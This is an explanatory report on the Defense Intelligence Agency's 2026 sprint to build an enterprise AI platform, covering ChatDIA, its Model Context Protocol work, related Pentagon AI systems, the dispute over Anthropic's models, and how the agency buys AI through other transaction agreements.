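# The Defense Intelligence Agency's 90-day sprint to build an enterprise AI platform

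## What did the Defense Intelligence Agency announce, and what has come of it?

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the Pentagon's agency for intelligence on foreign militaries. In August 2026 its chief artificial intelligence officer, Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney, said the agency was in a 90-day "sprint" to build an enterprise AI platform, which is one set of models, data connections and controls that the whole agency shares, in place of separate tools for each office. He also said the agency was working with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. If he meant calendar days, the 90 days ended by 10 November at the latest. No public report has turned up since then that the platform is finished or delayed.

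The DIA is a large organisation to build one platform for. Its workforce numbered 16,500, according to *Lieutenant General Jeffrey A. Kruse*, the agency's official biography of its previous director. It serves the Secretary of Defense, the military services and the combatant commands. The combatant commands are US military headquarters responsible for a region, such as Indo-Pacific Command, or a function, such as Strategic Command, which handles nuclear deterrence.

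The agency already had a chatbot, ChatDIA, on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), the US network for top-secret intelligence. ChatDIA uses a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes text in reply to a prompt. It was the first such chatbot on JWICS, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*, which covered a talk by Kinney in April 2026. The agency released it on a small scale in the autumn of 2025 and widened access in December. Kinney wanted agents next. An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over several steps by using software tools. It might query a database, read the results and choose its next query without waiting for a person.

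Kinney holds two posts at the agency. His official biography, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Major General Robert I. Kinney*, dates from October 2024 and lists him only as military and mobilization assistant to the director, an adviser on active and reserve forces. Kruse later made him chief AI officer as well, and War Room, the Army War College's online journal, confirms that he does both jobs at once. Some August reports on the project use one title and some use the other. Kinney had earlier worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, from 2019 to 2021.

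### The two panels

Kinney spoke first on Wednesday 12 August, in Tampa, Florida, on the last day of the DoDIIS Worldwide conference. He shared the panel with officials from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the FBI. The DIA hosts the conference and invites industry as well as officials and allies, according to the event description in MSAB's *DoDIIS Worldwide 2026* (2026), so part of his audience sold technology to agencies like his.

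DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* is the fullest account of Kinney's plans for agents. He said that a sprint to build the platform was already under way and that MCP was another "deliverable" in the works. He hoped to build agents on top of that "in the next year", but said he did not want to overpromise. He placed the interactions between agents mentioned in the headline further off, in the next two to five years.

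For that last stage, Kinney described how agents might work together in a combatant command. An agent for collection management (deciding which sensors and sources to point at which questions) would communicate with an agent in the operations staff, while others would handle logistics, planning and communications. This was not a description of the platform, and none of the August reports shows him promising agents within the 90 days.

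Two more reports of the Tampa panel describe the order of work. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve*, Kinney describes the current effort as "laying the foundation and the pipes" that agents would need. In *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA’s AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*, written for the trade site ExecutiveGov and based on a Federal News Network story of 13 August, Edwards (2026) reported that the DIA was updating ChatDIA to support MCP and agents. Edwards also reported that the agency planned to pair agents with legacy data (existing collections in older systems not built for AI) before trying them on particular missions.

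Kinney gave more detail two weeks later, on 27 August, at the Intelligence and National Security Summit in Bethesda, Maryland, where he appeared with Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW CDAO* dates the panel to 29 August in its text and 27 August in its photo caption, but the summit ran only on 26 and 27 August, according to its co-organiser, INSA (2026).

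GovCIO Media & Research reported that the sprint was still going on that day and that the platform would have four parts: a way to search internal documents and answer questions from them, a gateway for deploying and managing AI tools, an MCP connection to some legacy datasets, and a collection management capability. This is the only public list of what the DIA meant to build, and it is the reporter's paraphrase.

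The second report of the Bethesda panel, *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026), appeared in SIGNAL, the magazine of AFCEA, the summit's other organiser. It calls the gateway ChatDIA, while GovCIO Media & Research calls it "ChatDIA Gateway". The longer name is probably right, because ChatDIA was already the name of the chatbot. Someone who read only the SIGNAL article might think either that the chatbot did not exist yet or that the gateway already did.

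When Kinney said in Bethesda that "we're in the very early stages", he was talking about truly mature AI capabilities across the federal government, including at his own agency. The remark reflects his general caution, but it isn't evidence of whether the platform was on schedule.

### Has the DIA adopted MCP?

Headlines and summaries of the announcement often come down to two claims, that the DIA is building a platform and that it has adopted MCP. The second claim is stronger than anything Kinney is on record as saying. The wording runs as follows:

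- DefenseScoop, on the Tampa panel: MCP is a "deliverable" in the works, which will provide "a more universal way" to reach intelligence data.
- GovCIO Media & Research, on the same panel: the agency "is developing Mission Model Context Protocol capabilities".
- Edwards, relaying Federal News Network: the agency "is adopting" the protocol.
- GovCIO Media & Research, on the Bethesda panel: the platform "will include" an MCP connection to some of the agency's legacy datasets.
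- AFCEA, quoting Kinney in Bethesda: his team is "working to" MCP "certain legacy datasets". He uses the abbreviation as a verb.

All five describe work that was unfinished or still to come. The only use of the past tense is in the one-line description of Edwards's article for search engines and link previews, which describes the DIA as having "adopted an open AI standard". The article itself says "adopting". The difference looks like a result of ordinary shortening, but the description is what people see when they find the story in search results.

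The scope is also narrow. The only public descriptions of how much data the connections would reach are "certain" and "some". No report names a dataset, gives a number or specifies which of the agency's networks the work covers.

The DIA was probably not writing its own protocol, though DefenseScoop's phrase "a model context protocol" could suggest that it was. MCP is a published standard, and adopters build the software that connects their data to it. The word "Mission" in the second item may be the agency's name for its own set of connections, or an error in speaking or writing. No other report includes the word.

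The DIA may have been working on MCP before August, but the evidence is too weak to establish when the work began. *How the Defense Intelligence Agency is fast-tracking data and AI modernization*, a June 2026 DefenseScoop article sponsored by the contractor GDIT, covers a talk by the DIA's chief information officer, E.P. Mathew. According to the article, the agency was implementing a "Modular Component Platform (MCP)" so that diverse components could pull data at the same time. The abbreviation is the same and the purpose is similar, so the writer may have expanded the letters wrongly. But the article devotes a whole passage to modular components, so Mathew may have meant something else.

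On this evidence, it is fair to say the DIA had "adopted" MCP in the sense that it had chosen MCP as a way to connect its data to AI tools and was building connections to part of its older data. The evidence doesn't show that analysts were using MCP in August, or that the agency had made it the standard for all its systems.

The reports also leave it unclear whether MCP was part of the sprint. The Tampa coverage describes it as separate from the platform, either "another" deliverable or something the agency was "also" doing. GovCIO Media & Research's Bethesda report describes it as part of the platform. The Bethesda report is later and more detailed, so it probably deserves more weight. If the Tampa coverage is right, the 90-day deadline never applied to MCP.

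The claim that this is the DIA's first enterprise AI platform is plausible but thinly sourced. It appears in Edwards's article and the Federal News Network story behind it, but not in the other four reports. The claim fits what Kinney told the April audience, that when he took the job, he found a number of AI projects in separate silos.

### The 90 days

Nobody reported the day the sprint began, but its deadline falls between late August and 10 November 2026. The sprint was already running on 12 August, so its 90 days end no later than 10 November. It was still running on 27 August, so it can't have started before 29 May.

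This assumes calendar days, the natural reading of "90-day sprint". No outlet reported it as 90 working days, but if it was, excluding weekends and federal holidays, the sprint would run from 12 August to about 22 December and might not be over.

Searches of the news and the DIA's website up to early December 2026 found no announcement that the platform is complete, or of a delay or an extension. The most recent reports on the sprint are from the Bethesda panel.

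A few weeks of silence after 10 November is weak evidence about whether the platform arrived on time. The agency's existing chatbot runs on a top-secret network, whose users cannot post publicly about a new tool, and the DIA has no evident duty to announce an internal software release. Such news can be slow to emerge. The agency first deployed ChatDIA in the autumn of 2025, and Kinney was still explaining the rollout to a conference audience the following April. Silence would also be expected if the platform were late, since agencies rarely publicize delays.

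No report describes what the DIA would count as finished. To "stand up" a platform could mean a trial version for a few dozen analysts or a working service for all 16,500 staff. ChatDIA had a small release and a large one, months apart, and an official could honestly have called either one delivery. Without a published target, a future statement that the sprint succeeded would establish little unless it gave details such as how many people use the platform and which datasets it can access.

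Everything known about the sprint comes from one official, Kinney, who spoke on conference panels in Tampa and Bethesda. Three of the five articles draw on the Tampa panel and two on the Bethesda one, so comparing them can help verify what he said but not whether he was right about the state of the work. DVIDS's *DoDIIS Worldwide Conference 2026* (2026), the official media page for the Tampa conference, has photographs and videos but no transcript of his panel. The short quotations in the trade press are therefore the closest thing to a primary record.

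His superiors add nothing on this point. Lt. Gen. James Adams, the DIA's director, spoke at both events. In Tampa he listed six capabilities that the agency needs from its partners, including better open-source intelligence, common metadata standards and improvements to JWICS, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *5 Takeaways from DoDIIS 2026* (2026). He may have left an enterprise AI platform off the list only because the agency meant to assemble it itself. In Bethesda, his panel discussed AI in general terms, according to INSA's summary.

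The searches also found none of the documents that would normally settle such questions: a technical specification for the platform, a budget line, a contract under its name or test results. This is normal for a classified programme a few months old, but it means nobody has yet publicly confirmed that the platform exists, only that the agency intends to build it.

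## Why is the agency building its own platform?

Kinney's stated reason, given in April 2026, is that the DIA's AI work was scattered across "bespoke" or siloed projects. That explains why the agency wants one platform, but not why it needs its own when the Pentagon already runs shared AI systems for the whole military. Classification probably explains that better. ChatDIA works on a top-secret network, and when Kinney announced the sprint, the Pentagon's main chatbot could handle only unclassified information.

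### From scattered projects to Task Force SABRE

The DIA had tried to organise its AI work before. Bennet (2023) reported in *DIA to Operationalize AI in New Implementation Roadmap; Ramesh Menon Quoted* that the agency had a new AI strategy and that Menon, its chief technology officer, was promising a "maturity framework" to standardise metrics. Kinney's official biography of October 2024 doesn't yet mention the AI post, so the silos he found still existed at least ten months into that strategy.

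In Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026), Scott Kirkpatrick, the DIA's director for science and technology, gives the clearest example of the problem. One DIA centre analysed documents, photographs and video that US forces had collected in war zones, and another worked on open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available material. Both depended heavily on data and computing, and they sometimes bought things together, but they weren't making "integrated investments" in AI. The agency merged them while it was losing staff to a government-wide resignation programme and after an efficiency review had found redundant technical support. So it centralised partly to save money, as well as to improve its AI.

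Kinney took his findings to Kruse, then the agency's director, and warned that the agency risked "driving ourselves into irrelevance in a short period of time", Breaking Defense reported. His other remarks suggest he was worried about speed. An intelligence assessment is of little use if it arrives after a commander has had to decide, and Kinney said in his War Room interview that "the entire thing" for him was the decision cycle, and being able to "out-decide" adversaries.

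Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in Bethesda that the Army still teaches that a corps-level fire support cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day, but that forces using AI handled more than 1,000 a day in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign in Iran. (His total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day, so 1,000 looks like a peak.) According to GovCIO Media & Research, he argued that intelligence staff could not keep that many targets up to date by hand.

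The other pressure is the amount of data to process. In *DIA CIO Calls for Adoption of Agile, Data-Centric Modernization Models*, Bennet (2026) reported that the agency's chief information officer, E.P. Mathew, said defence and intelligence agencies were struggling to process the growing amount they collect. He proposed that they stop organising systems around individual applications and set data policy centrally. An agency that does this needs a common way for AI tools to access its data, which the platform is supposed to provide.

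Kinney's warning led the DIA to set up Task Force SABRE in 2025 to provide "foundational, enterprise-wide" AI capabilities and speed up their adoption. The task force had 12 months and probably started around March 2025, since a permanent organisation replaced it on 1 March 2026. Its 25 people were too few to write much software for an agency of 16,500, and it relied on fast contracts with outside suppliers.

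ChatDIA was the effort's most visible product. According to War Room, the DIA used quick technical successes such as ChatDIA, together with mandatory basic AI training, to overcome cultural resistance among its staff. A chatbot suits that purpose because people can try it on their own work without anyone redesigning the work first. It does much less to break down data silos. If it can't reach the agency's older data collections, it is one more separate tool, although a popular chatbot might make staff keener to have the data connected.

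### The Digital Modernization Accelerator

SABRE's permanent successor is the Digital Modernization Accelerator, which Kinney's staff nickname the "Maverick Accelerator". It has a central hub and several spokes, which are small groups inside the DIA's directorates and the combatant commands. The spokes work close to the people who do the intelligence work, find problems that AI might help with and experiment with solutions. The hub holds the scarce technical specialists, makes the spending decisions and sets the rules. Kirkpatrick said the hub would also run standardised testing and pick out successful projects for the whole agency to adopt.

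Foreign disclosure shows how this might work. Before the United States gives an intelligence document to an ally, a foreign disclosure officer has to check it and remove whatever that ally may not see. The work is slow, and it comes up wherever the DIA shares its reporting. Several offices might previously have each bought a tool for it, but now a spoke can identify the need, and the hub can test one tool and release it to everybody. The DIA has started using AI for these reviews and has set a start-up to compete with established suppliers for the work, according to a technology consultant's LegalTech Monitor account of Kinney's April talk.

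The enterprise platform would give the hub the technical means to spread successful tools across directorates. The hub can't do that if every directorate keeps its data in a different form and runs its own software. It needs a shared place to install each tool, connect it to data and control who uses it. Kinney has said the platform will provide an "ecosystem" for bringing in new capabilities.

If every project needs the hub's approval, testing and money, centralising can create a backlog, and an office in a hurry will be tempted to buy something of its own again. Nobody has published figures on how many projects the Accelerator has taken over, or how long its approvals take.

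The agency also sends combatant commands what it calls mission integration teams, each with three or four data scientists and engineers. The teams install software and help the command's staff reorganise their processes around it, on the theory that AI saves little if the old approvals and hand-offs remain. The first team went to Indo-Pacific Command as a pilot in January 2026. By April the DIA had sent others to Strategic Command and was forming more.

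### Are the claimed results real?

Two claims about this work have circulated, and neither comes with a published measurement.

The first is that ChatDIA was already "saving analysts hundreds of hours" by April 2026. This comes from the LegalTech Monitor account, in the consultant's own words and not as a quotation from Kinney, and Breaking Defense's report of the same talk doesn't include it. The claim is also ambiguous. If ChatDIA had saved a few hundred hours in total, that would be only a minute or two for each member of the DIA's workforce. If it had saved hundreds of hours for each analyst since the wider release in December, it would have freed at least a quarter of their working time, and the agency would surely have publicized it more. The account omits the number of users, the period, and whether the figure allows for the time analysts spend checking the chatbot's answers.

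The second claim, that the Indo-Pacific Command pilot was "a huge success", comes from Kinney, who was describing his own programme about three months after it began. He gave no figures in the published accounts, and no statement from the command has turned up. The DIA's decision to send teams elsewhere is some evidence that the pilot went well, because specialists are scarce and the agency could have used them at home. But the DIA made that decision, not the command, and it had promised its leaders speed, so it might have expanded even after a middling pilot.

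The DIA could gather better evidence without much difficulty. It could time analysts on similar tasks with and without ChatDIA and compare their errors, or report how long a command's planning cycle took before and after a team arrived. It may have done so privately. Menon's framework for standardising metrics suggests that the agency saw the need for such measurement in 2023. The public record shows only that the DIA released a chatbot and sent teams to two commands, and that the official in charge was pleased with this work.

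### Pressure from the White House

The DIA's reforms were well under way when the White House added its own pressure. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to speed up the use of advanced AI while protecting it from foreign theft and manipulation.

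The memorandum doesn't name the DIA, but it reaches the agency from two directions. The DIA is part of the Pentagon and also part of the intelligence community, and the memorandum gives orders to both the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence. Several of its provisions bear on the platform:

- By 3 October 2026, 120 days after the signing, these officials and the heads of agencies with intelligence arms had to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly take on the most advanced models "from multiple vendors".
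- By the same date, the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs had to begin setting up joint exchanges for data and models. Agencies would reach these from "multiple enclaves", meaning separately secured networks.
- Agencies may customise AI or develop it themselves where security or the mission rules out a standard commercial product. They must then share the result with other national security agencies "where possible".
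- Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The memorandum also included orders on standard testing methods, computing power and staff training, all with deadlines of 90 or 120 days. The privacy group EPIC objected to the memorandum's priorities, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

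The idea for the platform predates the memorandum. SABRE had its agency-wide brief in 2025, and Kinney was already talking about connecting the agency's applications in April 2026. The memorandum may well have affected the timing, since the sprint came within about three months of the signing, but the August reports don't quote Kinney making that connection.

The text partly supports an agency building its own platform. It supports using several suppliers and allows custom systems where security requires them. But the rule on sharing and the order for joint exchanges both weigh against a platform that serves only the DIA.

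### Does it duplicate the Pentagon's shared systems?

The closest comparison is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose chatbot service. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley leads, launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the first of several planned models, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors were eligible to use it. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August, four days after Kinney and Stanley appeared together in Bethesda.

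*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that all three models have clearance for Impact Level 5. Impact levels are the Pentagon's scale for what a cloud service may store and process. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, so a DIA analyst can't paste a top-secret report into GenAI.mil. In September 2026, a US official also complained to DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil had no API access (a way for other software to call the models directly) and that he couldn't build agents with it (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A photo caption in the same article describes the GenAI.mil task force training sailors to build agents, so what users could do may have varied. Either way, the DIA could not yet use GenAI.mil to build agents that work with top-secret data.

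Maven Smart System is a different kind of tool. It is Palantir's software for combining and analysing military data, and the Pentagon uses it in classified work. According to AFCEA, Stanley's office took over its management in spring 2026 and plans to extend it to more services and organisations. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. If it keeps replacing systems at that rate, it may reach the same combatant command staffs that Kinney imagines DIA agents working for.

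In May 2026, the Pentagon also made agreements to put commercial AI on classified networks. The eight companies involved are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, the agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for "highly restricted data". Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, said his office wanted to bring GenAI.mil to both levels. Mapes gave no date, and the agreements don't include one. If GenAI.mil does reach both levels, the DIA's best argument for a separate chatbot will be much weaker.

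All 18 intelligence agencies also share Osiris, a CIA system that summarises open-source intelligence, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Agentic AI Is Becoming the IC’s Most Critical New Capability*. At the Tampa panel, Michelle Aten of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said her agency wanted its AI agents to be available across the intelligence community, to avoid "running the same mile over and over again".

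One reason for the DIA to build its own platform is its top-secret data, which no Pentagon-wide chatbot is publicly known to have had access to by the time of the sprint. Another is that intelligence analysis must follow two directives from the Director of National Intelligence, which set standards for analysis and sourcing. Kinney considers it "absolutely unimpeachable" that the DIA must be able to explain where an answer came from. A general chatbot for travel forms and policy drafts doesn't have to meet this requirement, which Kinney said had already made the agency hesitate over some products.

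The third and strongest argument, which Kinney isn't on record as making, is that somebody has to connect the DIA's old datasets to AI tools, whichever chatbot the analysts end up using. The Pentagon can supply models, but it is unlikely to know what is in a 20-year-old DIA database or who may see which records. If the agency builds those connections to an open standard, a later version of GenAI.mil could use them too.

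The argument against a separate platform is that the DIA may pay for things the Pentagon is already buying, and that a single DIA platform would still be separate from the systems everyone else uses. A planner at Indo-Pacific Command could end up using GenAI.mil for unclassified work, Maven for operations and a DIA tool for intelligence, each with its own log-in and its own view of the data. The platform has no public budget, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the spending overlaps.

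NIPRGPT, an earlier military chatbot for unclassified work, had about 700,000 users. The Army blocked it over concerns about cybersecurity and data governance, and its operators shut it down on 31 December 2025, weeks after GenAI.mil arrived, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. The same article reports a defence official's complaint that NIPRGPT had been more capable than the early GenAI.mil. A second chatbot, CamoGPT, stayed in use on the military's secret-level network. NIPRGPT's closure suggests that a useful local tool can be replaced by a central one that is worse at first, and that its users then have to start again.

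On balance, the DIA has good reason to build the data connections and their controls, but much less reason to maintain its own chatbot in the long term. Whether the platform becomes another silo depends mostly on whether outside systems can use those connections. It isn't clear from the published descriptions whether they can, and neither account of the Bethesda panel records anyone asking Kinney or Stanley how their systems would fit together.

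### Which models does the DIA use, and what if one disappears?

No public source names the model behind ChatDIA. That matters because Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the Pentagon has since started removing them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". He was more likely talking about the department's main deployments than about every classified system, so his remark isn't good evidence that ChatDIA was running on Anthropic's Claude when the DIA released it.

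The removal followed a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes. When talks broke down early in 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign firms, and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. He said Maven had switched months earlier and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month.

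The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, which led to two court cases. In late August a federal district judge in California ruled for Anthropic in one, calling the government's actions "illegal and baseless". The other went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. According to Vincent, Michael said in September that the designation still applied because the appeals court had not suspended it while considering the case. Michael also said he expected to hear from the judges within a month or two.

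For the DIA, the episode supports the design Kinney favours. He told the Bethesda audience that he wanted "open architectures" and "plug and play" parts. If analysts and agents reach models through a shared gateway, the agency can in principle replace one model with another without changing the data connections. The Pentagon had a harder time moving off Claude because the model was deeply embedded in its systems and its contractors' systems, and the move took more than six months despite a presidential deadline.

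Swapping models has drawbacks, though. Two models given the same instructions and documents can produce different answers, so the DIA would have to repeat its testing after every swap, and analysts would have to learn where the new model tends to go wrong. Users may also lose a model they prefer. Michael said that people working with Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. The official who complained about GenAI.mil told DefenseScoop that he paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Part of that gap comes from the restrictions on government systems, so the remark is weak evidence of which model is better.

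Policy also rules out some parts, so the DIA can't treat them all as interchangeable. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of no more than a year. Observers largely took this as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The rule also covers subcontractors, so an agency that assembles its platform from many small suppliers has to know which model is inside each product it buys, even when the maker would rather not reveal it. MCP originated at Anthropic, but it is an open standard that the DIA can use with any company's models.

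## How can the agency buy AI in weeks?

The DIA can sign a contract for AI within weeks because it uses other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. Kinney has reported one that took 40 days. But the one DIA call for AI with a public timetable moved much more slowly. Twelve weeks after asking for prototypes in April 2025, the agency still had no date for full proposals. Even after a quick contract, the software needs security approval before analysts can use it on a top-secret network.

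### What is an other transaction agreement?

The name "other transaction" comes from the 1958 law that created NASA. Congress let NASA make contracts, leases, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", meaning deals that fitted none of the usual forms. Kinney traced OTAs back to NASA when he spoke in Tampa, according to GovCIO Media & Research. In 1989 Congress gave a temporary version of this power to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It later made the power permanent, extended it to the whole Defense Department and widened it from research to prototypes and production. The Pentagon's part of this history comes from *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

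An ordinary Pentagon contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of standard procedures and clauses. With an OTA, the agency and the company negotiate the terms from a "blank sheet of paper". The agency doesn't have to publish a formal request for proposals or use the regulation's methods for picking a winner. Its officials can work through draft terms with a company, which the rules for standard competitions largely prevent. The company can avoid building the special accounting system that many standard contracts require.

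The law on prototypes, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (10 U.S.C. 4022), keeps some limits. Agencies must use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", and federal procurement ethics rules still apply. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

- A nontraditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part in the project.
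- Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive decides in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Most AI purchases could easily meet these conditions. A company counts as nontraditional if it has gone at least a year without working on a Pentagon contract subject to the full cost accounting standards, so large companies can qualify. GAO lists Microsoft as one of the largest nontraditional OTA recipients, with $1.7 billion over four years. The definition of a prototype is just as broad, covering pilots of commercial technology for defence purposes, which would include putting a commercial language model on JWICS.

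The biggest advantage is that the agency can give a company the production contract without another competition, as long as it chose the company competitively for the prototype and the company completes the work. The agency can do this even if the original request didn't mention a production contract. The Pentagon itself decides whether the prototype succeeded. A production contract worth more than $100 million needs approval from one of a few senior officials, not including the DIA's director, and the Pentagon must notify Congress.

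This saves time but lets a small early choice determine who supplies a system for years. The open architectures that Kinney favours would reduce that risk.

The DIA hadn't used OTAs "in years" before Task Force SABRE, Kinney said in April 2026. The task force started using them just as the Pentagon began promoting them. A March 2025 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense made OTAs and commercial solutions openings the default for software development, according to MITRE's *Leveraging Streamlined Acquisition* (2025). In a commercial solutions opening, an agency describes a problem and invites companies to propose solutions, without specifying the product it wants. The DIA published one for SABRE a month later.

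### From a two-page paper to an award

The DIA usually starts with NeedipeDIA, a web portal that lists the agency's needs on both classified and unclassified networks. The public version has 11 categories, with AI and machine learning first, and its descriptions are very broad. Companies, universities and laboratories can respond. When the portal was about three years old, Federal News Network's *New DIA acquisition process invites tech firms to show their stuff* reported that the agency was using it to buy technology "in as little as a month".

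A purchase goes through these steps:

1. The DIA publishes an open invitation. A commercial solutions opening can lead to an OTA or a standard contract. The agency also keeps a broad agency announcement open until December 2028, which leads to standard contracts, according to Intelligence Community News' *DIA updates NeedipeDIA BAA for 2026*.
2. A company sends a two-page white paper that identifies the need and outlines a solution.
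3. The officials who have the problem, known as mission owners, review the paper. They may invite the company to discuss or demonstrate its product.
4. If they are still interested, the contracting office asks for a full proposal with technical details and a price.
5. The two sides negotiate and sign an agreement, provided the agency has the money.

NeedipeDIA, which the DIA describes as having a "low barrier to entry", covers only the early part of this process. The later steps are much harder for a newcomer. For the most sensitive SABRE work, a company needed access to a facility cleared for top-secret material by the time it submitted a full proposal. It also needed staff who had clearances or could get them in time. Few start-ups have such a facility, so many would have to partner with an established contractor, even though OTAs exist partly to bring in companies that don't normally work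 for the Pentagon.

### What happened to the SABRE call?

The DIA opened the SABRE call on 7 April 2025. It asked for white papers by 30 April and full proposals by 23 May, according to Intelligence Community News' *DIA issues CSO call for AI/ML Task Force SABRE*. It then moved the white paper deadline to 7 May. In a later amendment, the DIA (2025) extended its evaluation because of a "larger than anticipated number of submissions".

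The latest known version of the notice is dated 30 June 2025. The agency was due to tell companies that day whether it wanted further talks, which would run from 8 to 11 July. The dates for requesting proposals, receiving them and making awards were still "TBD". On that schedule, the talks would end 95 days after the call opened, before the DIA had asked anyone for a full proposal. Even the original plan allowed 46 days to reach the proposal deadline.

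Part of the delay comes from making it easy to apply. A two-page paper takes a company very little work, so more companies send one, and the agency's staff have to read them all.

No public record of an award under the call has turned up. The DIA may well have made some, since Kinney reported six OTAs through the task force in the following year. ChatDIA's first release in the autumn of 2025 also fits the timing, but no source connects it to the call. The notice allowed the agency to use standard contracts or award nothing.

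### Are the faster times believable?

Kinney gave his most precise figure in April 2026, when he said the latest of the six OTAs "went from RFI to award in 40 days", Breaking Defense reported. Agencies usually send out an RFI, or request for information, before they invite offers, so the 40 days seem to cover nearly the whole purchase, including the time before companies finished their proposals. Kinney didn't give times for the other five agreements.

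By August the total was eight or nine, according to Edwards, and the claimed time had fallen to "a matter of weeks, sometimes days", according to GovCIO Media & Research. Neither source names a supplier, product or price.

Forty days is believable. Officials on 18 weapon programmes told GAO that their OTAs took from about one month to 16 months to award. Awards took 45 to 370 days in an earlier GAO sample of 11 prototype agreements, and 27 days to eight months for agreements to develop COVID-19 vaccines. An AI tool should be simpler to buy than a weapon, so the DIA's award could reasonably take close to the shortest of these times.

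"Days" is harder to accept without a definition. If it means less than about four weeks for the whole process, the DIA has been faster than every award in those three samples. It may also mean the time from a finished proposal to a signature, or the time to add work to an existing agreement. The Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster, because the two sides may spend a long time negotiating terms that a standard contract would already include.

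### What does the consortium do?

The DIA can also buy through a recently formed consortium, which could help explain the shortest purchase times. GovCIO Media & Research describes the consortium as a 501(c)(3), the tax category for charities and similar nonprofits. No public source found so far names it, so its members, manager and fees are unknown.

In general, a consortium is a standing group of companies, universities and nonprofits that work in a particular area of technology. The government pays an organisation, typically a nonprofit, to manage the group. When an agency needs something, the manager can research the market, send the request to members and recruit new ones. Under one common arrangement, the government signs a base agreement and adds each new project as a modification, so the parties don't have to write a new agreement each time.

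Consortia handled about half of the Pentagon's spending on prototype OTAs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. In the four consortia that GAO examined, 80% to 85% of members were nontraditional contractors, but these contractors led only about 50% to 60% of the projects and often worked as subcontractors on the rest.

A company outside the consortium may never see a request that goes only to members. The managers also take a share of the money, and GAO had earlier found that this share ranged from 0.7% to 21.3% of a project's value at the consortia it studied. Spending records can omit the company that did the work. Of the 2,431 consortium records that GAO checked for 2023 and 2024, 395 records worth about $911 million listed the manager as the supplier. If the DIA's consortium uses the base-agreement arrangement, even an unclassified entry in the federal spending database might not identify the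 AI company.

### What does the Pentagon give up for speed?

GAO's most serious complaint is that the Pentagon doesn't know how well OTAs work. The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototype OTAs and $2 billion to production OTAs in fiscal year 2024, but it had no reliable count of the prototypes that had led to standard production contracts. The Pentagon's report to Congress for 2023 listed 48 such contracts. GAO checked them and found that only seven qualified.

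Pentagon officials replied that they had accidentally left a field out of that year's data request, and they put it back for 2024. The department also agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to track the standard contracts systematically and to report fully which consortium members do the work.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, did keep count. It awarded 450 prototype OTAs from 2016 to 2023 and moved 62 projects, about 14%, into production. That isn't necessarily a bad result, since prototypes are meant to show cheaply what doesn't work. But at the same rate, only about one of the DIA's eight or nine agreements would become a lasting product, so the number of agreements is a poor guide to what analysts will end up using.

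OTAs also tend to give the government less information about costs. One official who handled a production OTA told GAO that the government would have got a better deal with a standard contract, because the company would have had to disclose more about its proposed costs. Ten of the 18 weapon programmes used OTAs for prototypes and then moved, or planned to move, to standard contracts.

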